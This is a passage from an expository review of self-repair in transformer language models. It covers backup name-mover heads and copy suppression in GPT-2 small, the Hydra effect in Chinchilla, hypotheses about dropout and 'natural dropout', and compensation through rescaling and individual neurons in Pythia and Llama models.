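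To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output. They ablated heads by substituting their average output on sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, which do the task in roughly three steps. (A head attends to a position when it takes most of its information from there.)

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the word just after it, and record where the repeated name first stood.
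2. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this record to the end of the sentence. They steer the later heads away from "John", and Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, with S for "subject".
3. Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary".

The name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head, both counted from zero. On average they give 59% of their attention to the correct name. When Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The steering depends more on where the repeated name appeared than on which name it was. Reversing only the position information lowered the margin from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John".

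Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the name-movers. They attend to the same name and lower its logit.

### The backup name-movers

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name-movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads, most of which had contributed little before, were now raising the logit of "Mary". A backup head is one that does little for a task until the heads that normally do it are ablated.

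They kept eight backups, using a cut-off that they themselves call arbitrary. The eight are a mixed group:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend and copy much as the name-movers do.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it.
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and seems to lower its logit.

Six of the eight backups are in layers 9 and 10, the same layers as the name-movers, which limits how they can respond to ablation. Heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input, so 9.0 and 9.7 produce exactly the same output whether or not the name-movers are there. Ablation can only change how later steps process that output. Wang and colleagues picked the backups by their effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown, so these two may simply be modest contributors that became easier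 to see. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors networks that work without them. But other researchers later found compensation in a model trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues did not explain how the backup heads come to act when they do.

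### Copy suppression

Part of the answer came from the two heads that lower the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of the indirect-object sentences. They found that it has one main job, which it does in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that the next word will repeat one already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
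2. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

When everything the head does except copy suppression was deleted, the head kept 76.9% of its effect, measured against the model's predictions with the head's direct effect removed entirely. The head's weights are also consistent with copy suppression. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

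In the indirect-object task, the name-movers are the early copiers. Suppose they add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and head 10.7 subtracts 1 in response. If the name-movers are ablated, the 3 is lost but head 10.7 no longer subtracts 1, so the logit falls by only 2. McDougall and colleagues tested this by giving the two negative heads the input they would have received from name-movers on a sentence with unrelated names. The heads' preference for "Mary" over "John" almost vanished. Researchers call it erasure when a later component partly cancels an earlier component's output.

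This kind of self-repair doesn't require any head to take over the copying. Head 10.7 improves the model's predictions on ordinary text, with nothing ablated, and also reduces the model's overconfidence, which most other heads increase. Its compensation for missing name-movers can be explained as a by-product of this. McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why the head formed, and they point out that the reason a head forms in training may differ from what it mainly does at the end.

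Copy suppression accounts for only part of the repair. When the name-movers were removed, the two negative heads supplied 39% of the total change in how much later heads contributed to the margin. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which respond to the name-movers' prediction in the opposite way. When the name-movers predict "Mary", a backup head attends to "Mary" less, and when that prediction disappears, it attends to "Mary" more and copies the name.

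It is still unclear exactly what the backup heads respond to. The name-movers' output can be split into a part that directly raises the logit of "Mary" and a remainder. When McDougall and colleagues changed only the first part in the backups' input, most of the backups hardly reacted, even though that part is the obvious candidate for a signal that other heads are already predicting the name. The signal must lie largely in the remainder, which nobody has interpreted. Even the negative heads depend on the remainder to some extent.

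There are signs of copy suppression in other models. In GPT-2 medium, the same weight test picked out two of the three heads that most reduce the model's preference for the correct name. The effect also appears, though more weakly, in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda propose a more general account in which each layer refines the model's current prediction and corrects errors in it, including those an experimenter introduces.

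### What the backups contribute

In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues returned to the eight backups and measured how the two sets of heads depend on each other. They used one sentence template and replaced the outputs of ablated heads with zero. Their intact margin was 2.57 instead of 3.56. The table shows how far ablation reduced the margin.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the drops when ablated one at a time | Drop when ablated together |
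|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either set of heads alone does little damage, but removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate ablations combined. As in the double-knockout test in yeast, this suggests that each set compensated for the loss of the other. A random set of eleven heads showed no such excess damage.

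Even then, the model keeps about half its margin and still ranks the correct name higher in 71% of sentences, so the circuit has other ways to produce "Mary" besides these eleven heads.

In the intact model, the name-movers directly add 2.52 to the margin, which is nearly all of it. If nothing had responded to their removal, the margin would have dropped almost to zero. Instead, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads combined rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. The backups therefore supplied only about half of the compensation from attention heads. The other 133 heads include the two negative heads, and copy suppression probably explains much of that group's gain. The backups were already active in the intact model, where their 0.57 was more than a fifth of the margin.

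Head 10.6 is a typical case. Its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21, but the increase is small compared with the 2.52 that was lost. No single head replaces a name-mover, and the repair is the sum of many small changes.

To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers while holding the backups to their outputs in the intact model. This removed a further 0.57 of the margin. The response is also gradual. When they scaled the name-movers down a quarter at a time, the backups' outputs grew at each step, while those of randomly chosen heads hardly changed.

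### A score for finding backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups by accident. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that would find them on purpose, given only the list of name-movers. Their score for a candidate head compares two ablations:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the name-movers, then ablate the candidate as well, and measure how much the output changes between these two states.
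3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

A head scores near zero if its effect is large both before and after the name-movers are removed, or negligible both times. A backup head scores high because its effect grows once they are removed.

In symbols, let z₀ be the logits of the intact model, zᵤ the logits with head u ablated, z_S those with the name-movers ablated, and z_Sᵤ those with both ablated. The score is

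E(z_S − z_Sᵤ) − E(z₀ − zᵤ).

The function E gives the size of a change v in the logits:

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by these probabilities. This is the variance of the change over all possible next tokens, and Gong and colleagues average it over 96 sentences. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, and E correctly gives it a size of zero. The calculation never uses the right answer, so it could in principle work on tasks where nobody has marked one.

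### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that ablating heads one at a time can fail completely. Their proof uses a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not, let b be the output of a backup, normally 1, and let the model add

q + (1 − q) × b

to the logit of the correct answer. With the primary heads present, q is 1, the term in b is multiplied by zero, and the sum is 1 whatever the backup does. Now add an irrelevant head whose output is also normally 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. Ablating either head changes nothing. The gradient of the answer with respect to either output is zero as well, so methods that estimate a head's importance from gradients can't separate the two. Once the primary heads are gone, q is 0 and the sum is simply b. Ablating the backup now removes the whole contribution, and ablating the irrelevant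 head still does nothing.

The proof covers each head's output, its gradient, and the effect of ablating it alone, but not everything one can observe in an intact model. Gong and colleagues also ranked the heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name at the end of the sentence. This ranking needs no ablation and identified the documented backups slightly better than their own score did, but it requires knowing beforehand that name-movers attend to names. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output follows that of the name-movers did nearly as well without that knowledge.

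### How well the score works

Gong and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, while the best method that uses only gradients or single ablations in the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name-movers, without subtracting the effects in the intact model, scored 0.758, so most of the gain comes from comparing the model with and without the name-movers.

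To rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would produce the same ranking, they tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, in damage to the margin, and in how far their removal shifted the output. With these sets in place of the name-movers, the score fell to about 0.40, worse than guessing, so the backups respond to the loss of the name-movers in particular.

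A second worry is normalisation. Before each component reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size, so removing one large contribution makes all the others count for more. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling factors fixed, the score rose from 0.941 to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth. Rescaling therefore adds some noise to the score but doesn't create the signal.

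The figure of 0.941 still slightly overstates the method's accuracy, since only four of the eight documented backups are in its top eight. Which heads belong on the documented list is also debatable, because the list came from an arbitrary cut-off and contains two heads whose outputs cannot respond to the ablation. Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers together with either their own top eight heads or the documented eight, and compared the effects. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 on average, against 1.24 for eight random heads. They call this a close match, which overstates the agreement.

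### Results on eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models from six families, the largest with 8 billion weights. They studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the logit of "B". They fed each model a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, and identified its four strongest induction heads. They then used their score to choose ten more heads and ablated all fourteen. The table compares this score with other ways of choosing the ten, giving the damage to the model's predictions as a multiple of the damage when the ten were chosen at random.

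| Model | Conditional score | Single ablation | Gradient method | Next strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
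| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

The conditional score beat random choice on all eight models but was the best method on only four. Ablating heads one at a time, which should miss dormant backups, did better on three. The test probably isn't specific to backups, because it counts all the damage, and a head that matters in the intact model raises the total just as a dormant one does. The results show that the score finds important heads in larger models, but not that those heads are backups.

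In a second test, Gong and colleagues removed four different sets of primary heads from GPT-2 small, one set at a time. They measured each remaining head's contribution to the repair by fixing its output at its value in the intact model. They used three forms of prompt for each set, giving twelve cases. The score agreed with the measured repair in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

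### Degenerate or redundant

The backups have different weights from the name-movers, but this is very weak evidence against redundancy, because no two heads in a trained network have identical weights. The test for redundancy is again whether a backup and a name-mover behave alike in every context.

The case for degeneracy is strongest for the backup heads that behave differently from the name-movers on the task itself. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names, and 11.2 prefers the wrong one. In a sentence where the repeated name is the right continuation, these heads would presumably help and the name-movers would not. Wang and colleagues doubted on general grounds that gradient descent would produce perfectly redundant parts, and thought parts were more likely to look redundant when researchers study only a narrow slice of the text a model trained on. Parts that overlap only on that slice would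 be degenerate, but they did not test this.

The case for redundancy rests on the four backups that resemble the name-movers. They attend to the same name at the same point in the sentence and copy it in the same way, and nobody has shown that they do anything else. The only relevant measurement is indirect. Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers and the backups together and measured how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated text. The predictions changed, but less than half as much as when they removed the name-movers and random heads. So the eleven heads do something outside the task, but not much, and the measurement doesn't separate the backups' effect from the name-movers'.

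The negative heads fit neither description. Head 10.7 never takes over the copying of names. It has a different function, and removing the name-movers leaves it with less to do. This is closer to Wagner's distributed robustness, as when a cell reroutes its metabolism.

Heads such as 10.6 and 10.10 still need a study like the one McDougall and colleagues made of 10.7. A researcher would ablate each backup on a large sample of ordinary text, collect the passages where the predictions change most, and then ablate the name-movers on the same passages. Passages where only ablating the backup changes the predictions would show that the backup and the name-movers are degenerate. If the backup has no effect anywhere until the name-movers are ablated, and then copies exactly what they would have copied, it is functionally redundant, though its weights differ from theirs. The researcher would also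 have to ablate both together on ordinary text, since a backup's role there may be just as hidden as it is in the indirect-object task.

Wang and colleagues have already built sentences that would allow a quicker check. They put a short sentence about Mary, the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occur twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. They did not compare the backups with the name-movers on these sentences. If the two kinds of head rely on different cues to pick a name, their outputs should start to differ here.

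## Compensation between layers in a model trained without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup name-movers, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a model trained without it, a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When they ablated one attention layer, meaning all the attention heads at one depth, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted token than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. They concede that the name is imperfect, since sometimes only one head grows and the model's output usually still gets worse.

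### How they measured compensation

The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention and feed-forward layer in turn, replacing its output at the last position in the text with the same layer's output from a different prompt. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they used 15 for each ablation, for a total of more than a million altered runs. Outputs from other prompts are values that the network actually produces, whereas a layer that outputs only zeros may be unlike anything in its training.

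For most layers and prompts, the direct effect of a layer was larger than its total effect. The total effect was expected to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. Later layers therefore had to be making up the difference.

To measure how much they made up, suppose the experimenter ablates the attention part of layer m in a model with L layers. The compensatory effect is

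CE = Σ ΔDE(attention in layer l), for l from m + 1 to L, + Σ ΔDE(feed-forward in layer l), for l from m to L,

where ΔDE is a component's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The feed-forward sum starts one layer earlier because each feed-forward layer comes after the attention at the same depth.

Suppose the ablated layer had added 2 to the logit of "baseball". After the ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and a later feed-forward layer's rises from −0.6 to −0.2. The compensatory effect is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

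### Erasure and repair

The feed-forward layer in this example did nothing new. It had been lowering the logit and now lowers it less. McGrath and colleagues separate this from true repair with a toy model:

y = x + f(x, u).

Here u is the input, x is an early component that normally just passes u on, and f is a later component that can see both. An experimenter sets x to zero. Two choices of f leave the output y exactly as it was:

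- **Erasure:** f = −x. The later component always cancels the earlier one, so y is 0 with or without x.
- **Repair:** f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. The later component stays silent while x does its job and takes over when x fails, so y is always u.

Compensation in real models is partial. The table uses u = 10 and versions of f that make up for 70% of the loss. The last two rows are additions to the original toy model.

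| Later component | f before | y before | f after | y after | Compensatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, f = −0.7x | −7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Repair, f = 0 if x = u, otherwise 0.7u | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Mixture, f = 0.5u − 0.7x | −2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Straight-line repair, f = 0.7u − 0.7x | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The compensatory effect is 7 in every row, so it cannot distinguish erasure from repair. That requires knowing what the later component was doing before the ablation, and even this does not distinguish the second row from the fourth. The second has a switch that reacts to damage, while the fourth follows one fixed rule at all times and would look just like a dormant backup to anyone who compared only the intact and ablated models.

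### What the ablations showed

Both kinds of compensation appeared in the Chinchilla model. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict. They lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted this token was ablated.

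McGrath and colleagues then compared direct effects with compensatory effects across all the prompts, ablating one layer at a time. Compensation was strongest when they ablated the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. For every ablated layer past layer 13, compensation on average fell short of the full loss.

The fit was best at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. This means that the size of the compensation on each prompt closely tracked the size of the loss, not that later layers restored 92% of the loss.

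The kind of compensation changed with depth. After ablations in early layers, changes in attention played the larger part. By layer 22 the feed-forward layers predicted the response better, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from feed-forward layers erasing less. The most regular compensation in the study, the 92%, is therefore mostly reduced erasure, and very little of it comes from other attention heads making up for lost ones.

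In the intact model, a feed-forward layer that suppresses the most likely token opposes the attention layer that promotes it, much as the negative heads do in GPT-2 small, so it isn't a backup for that layer. Only the attention response could come from backups in the ordinary sense. McGrath and colleagues can't tell whether those backups would be degenerate or redundant, because they treated each layer, with its many heads, as a unit and tested only factual prompts. They leave open whether the same heads compensate on other kinds of text, and whether the compensation restores the information that later layers lost or only raises the same logit.

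Compensation was hard to see at both ends of the model. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so the measure could detect little there, and the last layers had few layers after them that could compensate. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports something similar for models that make predictions from tables of data. When the researchers skipped, repeated or swapped layers, performance often dropped and then recovered over the following layers. In one of these models, TabPFN 2.5, performance typically did not recover after interventions in the early layers.

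### Dropout and its evolutionary motive

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). At each training step, dropout sets a different random subset of the units to zero (half of the hidden units in that paper). In normal use, the whole network runs. Dropout is meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit becomes useful only in combination with certain others.

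The 2012 paper mentions an "intriguing similarity" to a theory of why sexual reproduction evolved. Sex ought to be a disadvantage, because it breaks up sets of genes that work well together. According to the theory, this is also its benefit, because a function that depends on a large set of co-adapted genes is fragile. It is more robust to achieve the function in several alternative ways, each with only a few genes, even if none of them is the best possible. The inventors of dropout gave the theory more weight in their 2014 paper, quoted in *Is it conceivable that neurogenesis, neural Darwinism, and species evolution could all...* (2023), where they present it as a motivation for the method.

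Several small sets of genes that can each do the same job come very close to what Edelman and Gally meant by degeneracy. But dropout resembles evolution only in the reshuffling. Gradient descent still sets the weights, and the program never compares thinned-out networks to discard the worse ones. If dropout did produce the backup heads, they would still come from instruction rather than selection, with parts of the network repeatedly switched off during training.

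Dropout was still a natural first explanation. Suppose a single head supplies the name "Mary". Whenever dropout damages that head's output, the model predicts badly, and gradient descent strengthens whatever else could raise the logit of "Mary". When the head is intact, the prediction is already good, so gradient descent changes the other heads little. Over many steps, this should favour heads that contribute mostly when the first one fails. One weakness of this explanation is that ordinary dropout zeroes scattered activations, whereas an ablation removes a whole head or layer.

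### What the Chinchilla result rules out

The Chinchilla model compensates without any form of dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues write that they disprove the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues. That is too strong, because the hypothesis was about the backups in GPT-2 small. Dropout may well have created or strengthened some of these, even though other models compensate without it. One could test this cleanly by training the same model with and without dropout and comparing the compensation.

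*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) provides some indirect evidence on whether dropout contributes. When researchers trained the model further on the indirect-object task, self-repair of head 9.9, one of the name-movers, grew steadily until it changed abruptly. They suspected that dropout, together with a general strengthening of the circuit, had added backup heads, but they did not test this.

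Dropout may reduce erasure, in which a layer reverses part of what an earlier layer wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured whether neighbouring layers write similar or opposing things into the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout after the attention and feed-forward layers may be the reason.

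A model trained without dropout may be freer to develop components that erase the output of others. When dropout removes a component, any component whose job is to cancel it does harm, so erasure is a form of the co-adaptation that dropout is meant to discourage. Chinchilla fits this explanation, but it is only one case. Model families also differ in many other ways, and GPT-2 small has negative heads even though it was trained with dropout.

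Dropout cannot explain self-repair in models trained without it. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* tests several models and notes that, according to their technical manuals, none were trained with dropout.

### Why a model would repair damage it never meets

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect puzzling because language models don't lose layers in use, so the compensation seems to waste parameters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of experiments that remove heads, calls the redundancy "functional rather than wasteful" because models keep working when components fail or are removed. But components don't fail or disappear outside the laboratory, so this benefit can't explain how the redundancy arose.

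Compensation in a model trained without dropout is less puzzling if the mechanisms behind it also help the intact model. Erasure can improve the intact model's predictions, as it does in the copy-suppression head of GPT-2 small. Repair by later attention layers may also help in normal use. The replacement outputs came from other prompts, so an ablated layer behaved much as it would if it had failed to find the relevant fact. Layers must fail this way quite often when the wording is unusual or the clue is far back in the text, and a later layer that can find the fact would then be useful.

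Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis is that many heads can do a given task, and each does it only if an earlier head has not. If an experimenter ablates the first head, a later one does the task instead. In support, they fed the backup name-movers the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. The backups also copied names on more general text with nothing ablated.

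On this account, self-repair is a by-product of how layers normally share computation. Rushing and Nanda say they at first assumed models were repairing themselves on purpose. Similarly, in yeast, genes that protect against heat and starvation also happen to protect against mutations.

### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's distinction between a trait's current use and its origin. Perhaps the Hydra effect has no use in the finished model but was useful during training. Gradient descent may occasionally break a component, a kind of "natural dropout", and the network would then benefit if other components could compensate. The researchers stress that this is a conjecture. They also mention superposition, in which a network packs more features into its layers than it has room to keep apart, as another possible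 explanation.

The conjecture is the nearest thing in the literature to a selectionist explanation of self-repair, but it can be read in two ways:

- **As instruction:** A broken component raises the error, and gradient descent strengthens other components to bring the error down again. The damage does what dropout would have done, and the cover is a calculated correction.
- **As selection:** Circuits inside the network happen to differ in how much cover they have. When an update breaks a part, training soon rewrites the circuits that had no cover, while the covered ones carry on. After many breakages, most of the surviving circuits have cover.

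The second reading meets the definition of a selectionist explanation because the variants exist first and some of them persist, although none of them reproduce. McGrath and colleagues don't say which reading they have in mind.

Either way, gradient descent responds to the present error and does not reward protection against future breakages. The gradient for a fully dormant backup is zero until something breaks, as in the small example of Gong and colleagues. Nothing maintains the backup between breakages, and many training runs shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would wear it away. The same problem applies to spare genes. In the model of Nowak and colleagues, a backup gene lasts if the primary gene fails often enough by accident. Natural dropout would likewise need repeated breakages to preserve a backup, unless the backup also had another function.

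The conjecture makes predictions that someone could check:

- Some components should suddenly lose their function between one saved version of a model and the next.
- Training with larger steps, which should break more components, should leave more self-repair.
- Cover should develop after breakages, and mainly for the components that broke.
- Breaking components on purpose during training should increase self-repair.

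The selectionist reading also predicts that backups existed before circuits broke, and that circuits without backups disappeared more often. Researchers would have to follow individual circuits through training to test this. If self-repair is instead a by-product of the normal division of work, it should develop even in a training run where nothing breaks.

### Later evidence on the conjecture

No direct test of natural dropout seems to have appeared since 2023, but two studies from 2026 bear on it indirectly. Patrawala and colleagues tracked the correction between neighbouring layers during the training of three open models. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through, had appeared by 21%, and strengthened from then on. They weren't looking for breakages, so this slow growth doesn't rule out natural dropout. But the correction occurs on nearly every token in undamaged models, so past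 damage isn't needed to explain it.

Patrawala and colleagues also scaled a layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to double its original strength. The next layer's opposing output grew almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output in some cases pointed in the direction the missing contribution would have had. They caution that this last effect may come from a separate mechanism.

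Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether compensation switches on abruptly or grows linearly with the change in a neuron's signal. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion weights judge statements from Known-Facts as true or false. Known-Facts is a collection of 1,209 facts that may be the source of the Chinchilla prompts. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved the signal in these neurons from its normal value, through neutral, to the value it would have had for the opposite answer, and measured what later units contributed at each step.

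Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these opposed it. Their responses were close to linear: lines fitted to three settings of the signal predicted the responses at settings in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. A switch would have stayed flat until the signal fell far enough and then jumped. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the name-movers' signal.

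Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an ablation only releases an opposition that already existed. In the toy model's terms, the later units follow rules of the form f = au − bx, like the mixture in the table. A backup that helps before the ablation can also follow such a rule, if a is larger than b. Head 10.6 in GPT-2 small, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers, would fit this rule with au = 0.21 and bu = 0.14.

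If this is right, there is no special response to damage for natural dropout to explain. The conjecture could still be true of how the couplings first formed, which Ahmad and colleagues did not study. Their evidence is also narrow, since it covers one task, apart from the check on GPT-2 small, and they chose the units because their weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood. The attention in layer 20 is the best case for a true replacement in the Chinchilla model, but nobody appears to have tested whether it responds linearly or switches on abruptly.

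## Self-repair on ordinary text in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models

The compensation in GPT-2 small and the Chinchilla model appeared on narrow sets of prompts, such as sentences about gifts and unfinished statements of fact. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in ordinary text, where a head's function can change from one word to the next. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a million tokens of The Pile, the dataset it was trained on. They ablated one attention head at a time, replacing its output with the one it produced on an unrelated passage, and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They repeated the experiment on other Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, using less text for some of them.

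### Partial, noisy and sometimes excessive repair

Their measure is

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. A head's output on an unrelated passage usually adds almost nothing to that logit, so ΔDE is about minus the head's original direct effect. The measure can be negative, for instance when later components needed the head's output and now do worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and set it aside.

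Most heads contribute much to the prediction on only a small share of tokens. The averages for each head therefore cover the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family. The repair was usually incomplete, so the logit still fell somewhat.

Self-repair varies a lot from token to token, which the averages don't show. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect on a given token had no clear relation to how much the logit changed when the head was ablated. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit was higher without the head. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar noise when they ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda expected that smaller ablations might give cleaner results, but theirs were also noisy.

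Overshooting is weak evidence against the idea that these mechanisms exist to repair damage. A mechanism favoured because it replaces a lost head should bring the logit back to roughly where it was, whereas a side effect need not. The evidence is weak because evolved repair can overshoot too, as when a wound grows too much scar tissue.

### Repair by rescaling

Heads in the last layer of the Pythia models also showed self-repair. The models run the attention and feed-forward layers at each depth in parallel, so neither kind of layer comes after these heads, and only the final rescaling could have produced the self-repair. Before converting the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains has a larger effect on the logits.

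If nothing else changes, the new logit is whatever remains without the head's contribution, enlarged by S/S′:

new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE).

Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

and subtracting ΔDE as well gives

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE).

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 10, and the scale ratio is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and enlarging that by 2% gives 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.19. The 2% change in scale makes up for 38% of the head's direct effect because it applies to the whole remaining logit, which is much larger than the head's contribution.

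The stream gets shorter for a simple geometric reason. Let h be the head's output and r the rest of the stream. The squared length of the whole is

|r + h|² = |r|² + 2 r·h + |h|²,

where r·h is positive if the two point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. Setting h to zero leaves |r|², which is smaller unless r and h are quite strongly opposed. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zeroing its output shrank the scale every time. Replacing its output with its average did so on 98.75% of tokens, and replacing it with its output on other text did so on 90.66%. The replacement output has a length of its own, so in that case the stream shrinks only if the original output was better aligned with the rest. It often is on these tokens, probably because other components are predicting the same word.

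Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating the figure as precise. They used only the top 2% of tokens for each head and clipped values to between 0% and 100%, because a few tokens with tiny direct effects otherwise produced extreme percentages. But clipping can produce a positive average from noise alone. If rescaling added 200% of the direct effect on half the tokens and removed 200% on the other half, the unclipped average would be zero and the clipped average 50%. Rushing and Nanda also describe the 30% in one place as a share of the direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair, which is usually smaller.

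The measured amount of self-repair also depends on whether one uses a token's logit or its margin over a rival. Suppose that in the example above a rival token has a logit of 8, to which the head contributes nothing. Without rescaling, ablating the head would reduce the margin from 2 to 1.5. Rescaling enlarges both logits by 2%, which makes the margin 1.53. It therefore restores 38% of the loss in the logit but only 6% of the loss in the margin. If the rest of the model prefers the wrong token, rescaling increases that token's lead.

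This may partly explain why Ahmad and colleagues, who measured the margin between "true" and "false", attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. They also pushed a neuron's signal towards its value for the opposite answer, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

Repair by rescaling can occur without selection for repair. Engineers include rescaling to keep training stable, and a network with random weights would also divide its activations by a smaller number after losing a head. No other component takes over the lost function, so this share of self-repair is not evidence of degeneracy or redundancy.

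### Neurons that erase less

Much of the compensation in the Chinchilla model was reduced erasure by feed-forward layers. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect, which they call anti-erasure, to individual neurons. (A neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, with a strength that depends on the text.)

They ablated a head just before the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution had risen the most. Before the ablation, this neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and afterward it lowered it less. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so its total would have hidden the erasure.

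A few neurons accounted for much of the self-repair. After a head in Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last feed-forward layer compensated for 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. The neurons involved changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

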